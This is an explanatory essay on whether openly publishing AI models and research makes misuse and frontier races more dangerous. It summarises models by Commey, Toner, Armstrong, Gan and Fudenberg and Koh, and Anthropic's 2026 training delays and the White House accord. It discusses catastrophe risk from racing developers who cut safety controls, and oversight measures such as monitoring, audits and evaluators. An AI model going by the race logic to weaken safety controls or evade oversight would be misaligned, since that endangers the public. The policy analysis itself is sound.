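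Supporters of openness reply that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what attackers can already do. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk. They caution that it is hard to estimate, and that many small increases can add up to a large one. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a reviewer who compares it only with that one may approve them all.

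### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model protects people only if it delays the attackers they fear, and sometimes the delay is very short. Google published a paper on copying the style of images but withheld the code because it worried people would use the method to mislead others. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced the technique in 11 days and published it.

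Daniel Commey models how long withholding an AI system delays three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the system, train their own on its answers or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often lack these options. Opportunistic misusers would do harm if it were easy, but won't make much effort to get a substitute.

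Commey assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, so the probability of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Commey sets the rate at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the developer releases the model immediately, everyone has it, and each group's gain after a year is the share of the group that would otherwise still lack a substitute.

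| Group | Rate per year | Would have a substitute after a year | Gains access through release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | close to 0 | almost none | almost 100% |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, if the model is equally useful to both. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries, at 1.10 units of capability compared with 0.95 for defenders. The gain after a year is then 0.43 units for adversaries (1.10 × 0.39) and slightly more for defenders, at 0.47 (0.95 × 0.50). Over periods shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more, because few in either group would have found a substitute by then.

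Commey does not conclude that developers should release their models. Opportunistic misusers gain almost the full benefit of release, and there may be many of them. The main result also reverses if defenders can get substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. Defenders might get substitutes faster if a company gave many trusted defenders early access to a hosted model and guarded its weights well.

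To compare policies, Commey adds the benefits of access, the harm from misuse, and a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse. A higher score is better:

| Policy | Score with the baseline inputs |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release after 1.72 years | −1.07 |
| Immediate release of the weights with safeguards | −1.11 |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.46 |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 |

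The best policy in Commey's baseline is to give defenders a head start, although immediate release with safeguards does almost as well. Removable safeguards help because Commey assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work only 13% less effective. The best delay is near the two-year maximum the model allows, so Commey warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

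All these inputs are assumptions, including the two rates, the model's usefulness to each group and the harm from misuse. When Commey varied 13 of the inputs over 2,048 combinations, release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

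Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders obtain substitutes for a withheld model. The lags between closed and open-weight models don't measure this, because a spy may get a model before its release and a hospital may need years to put a published one to use. The assumption that each group finds substitutes independently is also doubtful, because when Moonshot publishes weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, withholding another model delays both groups about equally, and the difference between them depends on how quickly they can use what they download.

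The model is therefore most useful as a list of things to find out before a release. For instance, if a hostile state already has an equivalent AI model, withholding another one won't take that ability away, but may deprive defenders of it. Withholding can still be worthwhile if it stops enough opportunistic misuse.

### Using the delay to prepare

Before an AI capability becomes widely available, governments and companies could use the time to protect themselves against it. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal to permanently keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

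Toner thinks this would fail because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A government can keep track of the few giant data centres that train the best models. But to stop anyone from having AI that can help a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more and more people as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

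Toner suggests that governments could use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security. Developers could build the newest models' abilities into widely used security software before attackers have equivalent models. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software vulnerabilities found by AI, checks them and sends them to the organisations that need to act. It has begun receiving reports, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

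The speed of repair determines whether the buffer is long enough. Commey gives a formula for the probability that a chosen defender finishes installing protection before adversaries have a substitute and before the developer releases the model:

probability = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* the length of the head start in years. In the baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. With *λ* at 0.95, defenders have a 70% chance of finishing in time with a one-year head start, 60% with six months and 50% with four months. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start gives only an 11% chance, and even an unlimited one would not raise it. Slow organisations therefore need help installing protection more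 than they need extra time.

Falling prices shorten the buffer most for attackers with little money. Suppose it costs $1 million to reproduce a dangerous ability, and a criminal group can spend $10,000. The group must wait two years if the price falls tenfold each year, but only one year if it falls a hundredfold. Open weights can end the wait sooner, because the group doesn't have to pay for training. It must still pay to run the model, but this may not cost much. The AI Security Institute estimates that a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs little more than a dollar, though Commey points out that the estimate uses advertised prices and leaves out the attackers' own labour.

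Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep a new model's weights private for a while, which delays wide access, and researchers can predict dangerous abilities earlier, so preparations start sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, because tests suggested such models were close.

One objection is that defenders will always have the newest AI and can use it against attackers who have older models. Toner thinks this will only partly work. A newer model may find a flaw in a hospital's software immediately, but somebody must still test the fix and install it. Toner also accepts that the whole strategy could fail if AI improves so quickly that several new dangers appear within a few years.

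This plan seems better than permanent restriction for dangers that people can reduce by preparing, such as attacks on outdated software. It is weaker where no good defence exists. If protection against a new microbe would take ten years to develop, a one-year buffer won't be enough, and delaying wide access may be the only useful measure for most of that time.

### Depending on a few publishers

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have downloaded, but those who build on it still need someone to publish a better one. A few publishers' decisions affect a huge number of projects. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hugging Face figures in its latest version showing that, by August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

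Companies' decisions about whether to publish their models can change quickly. Alibaba had long published its smaller models and kept its largest ones, the Max series, private. On 13 August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a model of that class, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max without weights and promised only smaller versions, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported. In April, Meta had introduced Muse Spark as a closed model after years of publishing its Llama models.

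A company may have commercial reasons to publish less. Xu and colleagues analyse a developer whose customer builds a product on its model and may later switch to a rival. Published tools and documentation make the model easier to adapt, but some of them also help the customer adapt the rival's. If the customer will probably leave anyway, the developer does best to publish everything and charge a high fee while it can. If it has a chance of keeping the customer, it may publish less to make switching harder. Once the customer has learned enough about the developer's model to want to stay, the developer can be more open again.

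In this analysis, a law that requires full openness can backfire. A developer that no longer expects to keep the customer may raise its price, so the customer invests less in adapting the model. These results are theoretical and not based on data about what companies have done, but they suggest that a developer that is open while attracting users may become less open once it has them.

Governments can also affect what companies publish. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that exceeded any of three limits, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

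- training compute of at least 10^26 calculations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten, which could be for general ability, usage, safety or some other measure.

No released Chinese model had reached the first limit by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. But Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the second limit. More models are likely to exceed it, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

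The draft would still allow open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. For open-source work, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences that let exports go ahead once a company has registered them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk says companies might hurry to publish large models before the rules become final. But a company that can now decide for itself whether to publish would need the state's approval, which the government could later make harder to get.

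Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, so it would exceed the limit if Alibaba published its weights. But the draft may not be why Alibaba withheld them. Keeping its best model closed also brings customers to its cloud services, and Alibaba was worried enough about misuse to filter cyberattack material from the training data, as Moonshot had done.

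The US government might also restrict the use of these models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor, whose Composer 2 uses a Kimi model as its base. The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

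If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, or American users had to give them up, those users could turn to Amazon's Ergo. At its release, though, Ergo was almost three times as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Where the law allowed it, they could also keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded. But if closed models kept advancing and nobody published anything better, a follower three months behind would be 15 months behind a year later, unless it could afford to train a better model itself.

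## Whether close competition leaves room to slow down

The closer a leading developer's followers are, the less time it can spend on safety without losing first place. Public advances help followers stay close, so openness may make a race more dangerous. Mathematical models of this question give conflicting results. In some, a tighter race is riskier, while in another the race ends if everybody publishes everything at once.

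### Bostrom's argument about pausing

Bostrom thought that some of the work of controlling a very capable AI might depend on details of the finished system, so developers could not do it in advance. Suppose this work takes six months once the rest of the AI is ready. A leader that is nine months ahead can finish it and still be first. But if shared research has brought a rival to within three months, the rival will overtake the leader halfway through. The leader must then either skip the work or let a possibly less careful developer go first.

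Sharing also brings more developers close to the frontier. If each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate controls, the chance that at least one is willing is 14% with three developers and 64% with 20. A larger group also finds it harder to agree on a pause.

Controls may also make the AI itself less effective. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead in technology or computing power could use the slower AI until it found a better method, but one with a narrow lead would fall behind. Bostrom added that openness might speed up other AI research more than safety research, since safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway.

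### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

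Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by *Δ*. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader chooses a higher safety level than that, the second team does better by cutting safety and winning. With *e* at 1 and a gap of 0.8, the leader runs a 20% risk of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%.

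Armstrong and colleagues compared this with races in which teams know less. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* is 4. At that value, teams' capabilities can differ by up to four times what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
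| Five teams, enmity 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, and cutting safety a little seldom changes who wins. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, but they rarely win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if a strong rival is just behind. But when both *μ* and enmity are low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

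Teams in such a race can learn from published test scores how close they are to their rivals. Published methods make the teams' abilities more alike, which a smaller *μ* can represent. If *μ* falls from 4 to 1, the risk with five fully informed teams and an enmity of 1 rises from 45% to 83%. However, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk in their model.

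### Why publishing everything might end the race

The economist Li Gan reached a very different conclusion about openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, which raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all three laboratories would lose everything. But a laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

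Each laboratory compares the benefit of another month's delay with a hurdle. The benefit is the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff. For a racing laboratory, the hurdle is:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of speed on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the laboratories' total value. With Gan's values (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5), the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. It would be lower because one of them wins the prize at any pace, so the group gains nothing by racing for it, and because the rule would be based on the whole risk instead of one laboratory's third of it.

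| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately, a discovery brings the end of the takeoff closer for all of them equally. No laboratory can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research also affects the shared risk and the shared finishing date in the same proportion. Each therefore weighs the two as it would under a common rule, and all three slow down to the 69-month pace without any agreement.

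The figures are much less certain than the reasoning. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, not a prediction. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75%, but by only 21 if it is 25%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5 to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff.

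The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Under the common rule, they cut capability research to less than 1/800 of what they do when racing, which real companies would be unlikely to do voluntarily.

### Why partial publication may be the worst case

The models disagree mainly because they treat the last step differently. Bostrom's developers share their research, but one of them still gains an advantage by finishing first. The same is true in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even if all the teams are equally capable. In Gan's ideal case, nobody can finish first, because the final discovery becomes public like all the others.

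Gan also holds safety spending constant, so no laboratory can get ahead by dropping precautions. In the 2013 model, dropping precautions is the only way to get ahead. And Gan assumes that all laboratories benefit equally from a published finding, but in practice a company with more chips could use it sooner.

Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of the ideal, because companies publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. By Gan's formula, a laboratory that finishes three months before two equal rivals has a 39% chance of the prize instead of 33%, and one that finishes six months before them has a 44% chance. Companies that publish six months late therefore still have a reason to hurry.

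Partial publication may therefore combine the disadvantages of openness and secrecy. Older findings help followers catch up, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. The newest findings stay secret, so companies still benefit from being first. Partial publication may also let more companies compete. In Gan's calibration, two racing laboratories face a 53% risk of catastrophe and four face 81%. That calculation divides a fixed amount of risk among the laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own risk instead, each laboratory may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

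The AI industry in 2026 looks more like this middle case than either extreme, because the leaders keep their best methods secret while many followers publish theirs. Nobody has calculated the middle case in either model, so this conclusion is an inference from the two extremes.

### Hidden progress

So far, each developer has made a single decision, but real companies can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety research.

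What they do depends on the danger. In the model, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard, roughly the average risk per unit of time in an all-out race, has two important thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing.
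- Between that value and (1 − *g*) × *α*, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing can sustain itself and constant racing can't.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning.

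Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.7, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is at most 0.2 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.6. The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is higher because each has more to lose if a race begins. Delays before deployment do occur, as with Anthropic's three unreleased models.

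The other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm can't restart once it stops. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. But faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that would soon hear of its rival's stop can wait for the rival to stop first. In the model, the race always ends in disaster if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

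At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Knowing a rival's progress raises the danger in the 2013 model but usually helps in these two. Teams in the 2013 model decide only once, so they can use the knowledge only to cut their safety to what the gap allows. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down, and then slow down too. Today's AI companies seem closer to these firms, since they release new AI models every few months.

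A company can also reveal its progress without revealing its methods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could report on that progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text during pre-training had improved over time. It asked others to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to monitor the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

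### First place in the autumn of 2026

The leading companies were very close in October and November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, though only selected users had access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 in first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second, though Google said Neon led a separate index of coding agents. First place on the Artificial Analysis index had therefore changed at least twice in three weeks.

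Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points more than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. But eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

AI companies release models so close together that one can lose first place during a pause of a few weeks, though it may have a longer lead with its unreleased models.

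### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

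Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it uses any newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from all frontier developers.

Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will achieve much less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other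 research continues during the delay.

The group expects more from the waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All these estimates depend on one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

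If the training delay really sets back progress by only a few days, it also shortens Anthropic's technical lead by only a few days, so it isn't good evidence that a leader could stay ahead through a long pause. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos was a harder test. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was in first place again by November. But its own staff had been using a version of Mythos since February, so the decision had delayed sales more than research.

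Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the new delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Competitors can't respond to a pause they can't verify, so this is a serious weakness if the aim is to persuade them to slow down.

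A waiting period required by law would apply to every American competitor, so none would lose its place to another by complying. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei had not explained how to keep the regulators trustworthy. Le Pogam also thought such rules would protect established companies, which can afford lawyers.

### The White House accord

The American companies do have a joint agreement, but it doesn't limit their speed. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promised to set up four layers of safety controls:

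- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says that turning these steps into law may make sense over time. It doesn't require the companies to publish the audits, so their rivals may learn little from them.

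In Gan's model, safety controls without a speed limit would help only partly. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace.

A voluntary promise by one company to slow down would achieve even less. If one of Gan's three laboratories adopted the coordinated pace alone, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

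### What a lead is good for

Some people conclude that a careful developer should build up a lead and later use it to work on safety. Bostrom's argument supports this, since a leader that is nine months ahead can pause for six months and still be ahead. Amodei makes a similar case for countries. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

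Building a lead may speed up the race. Anthropic hopes to set an example that other companies will follow, which it calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes others race by racing towards superintelligence itself, and that it could set the same example from second place.

The American lead over China may also be too short to allow a long enough slowdown. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own estimate the lead is at most about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying to negotiate.

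A slowdown might shrink the lead less than these figures suggest, because followers depend partly on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or grow. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

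Within the United States, however, later releases would make it harder for companies to trust that everyone is slowing down, because they would go longer without seeing one another's progress. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting what the unreleased models can do.

Even a leader that keeps its advantage needs a plan for using it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what a country would do if it built human-level AI a year or two before China. China would know that human-level AI was possible, and could borrow, steal or imitate much of the method. The winner could sabotage Chinese projects, seek a ban and enforce it with air strikes, or share the technology to appease China. It could do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and doesn't accept "ask the AI" as a plan. The United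 States faced the same problem after it built the first atomic bomb.

Bostrom answers that the leader could use the time to make its own AI safe and to achieve enough global coordination to stop others from launching more dangerous systems. Coordination is harder and would require one of the choices Gwern wants people to state openly. Even without coordination, the safety work could help if the leader published its methods, a form of openness Bostrom considers probably beneficial. But if the controls depend on the details of each system, every follower will need its own six months to build them, and its rivals may be just as close.
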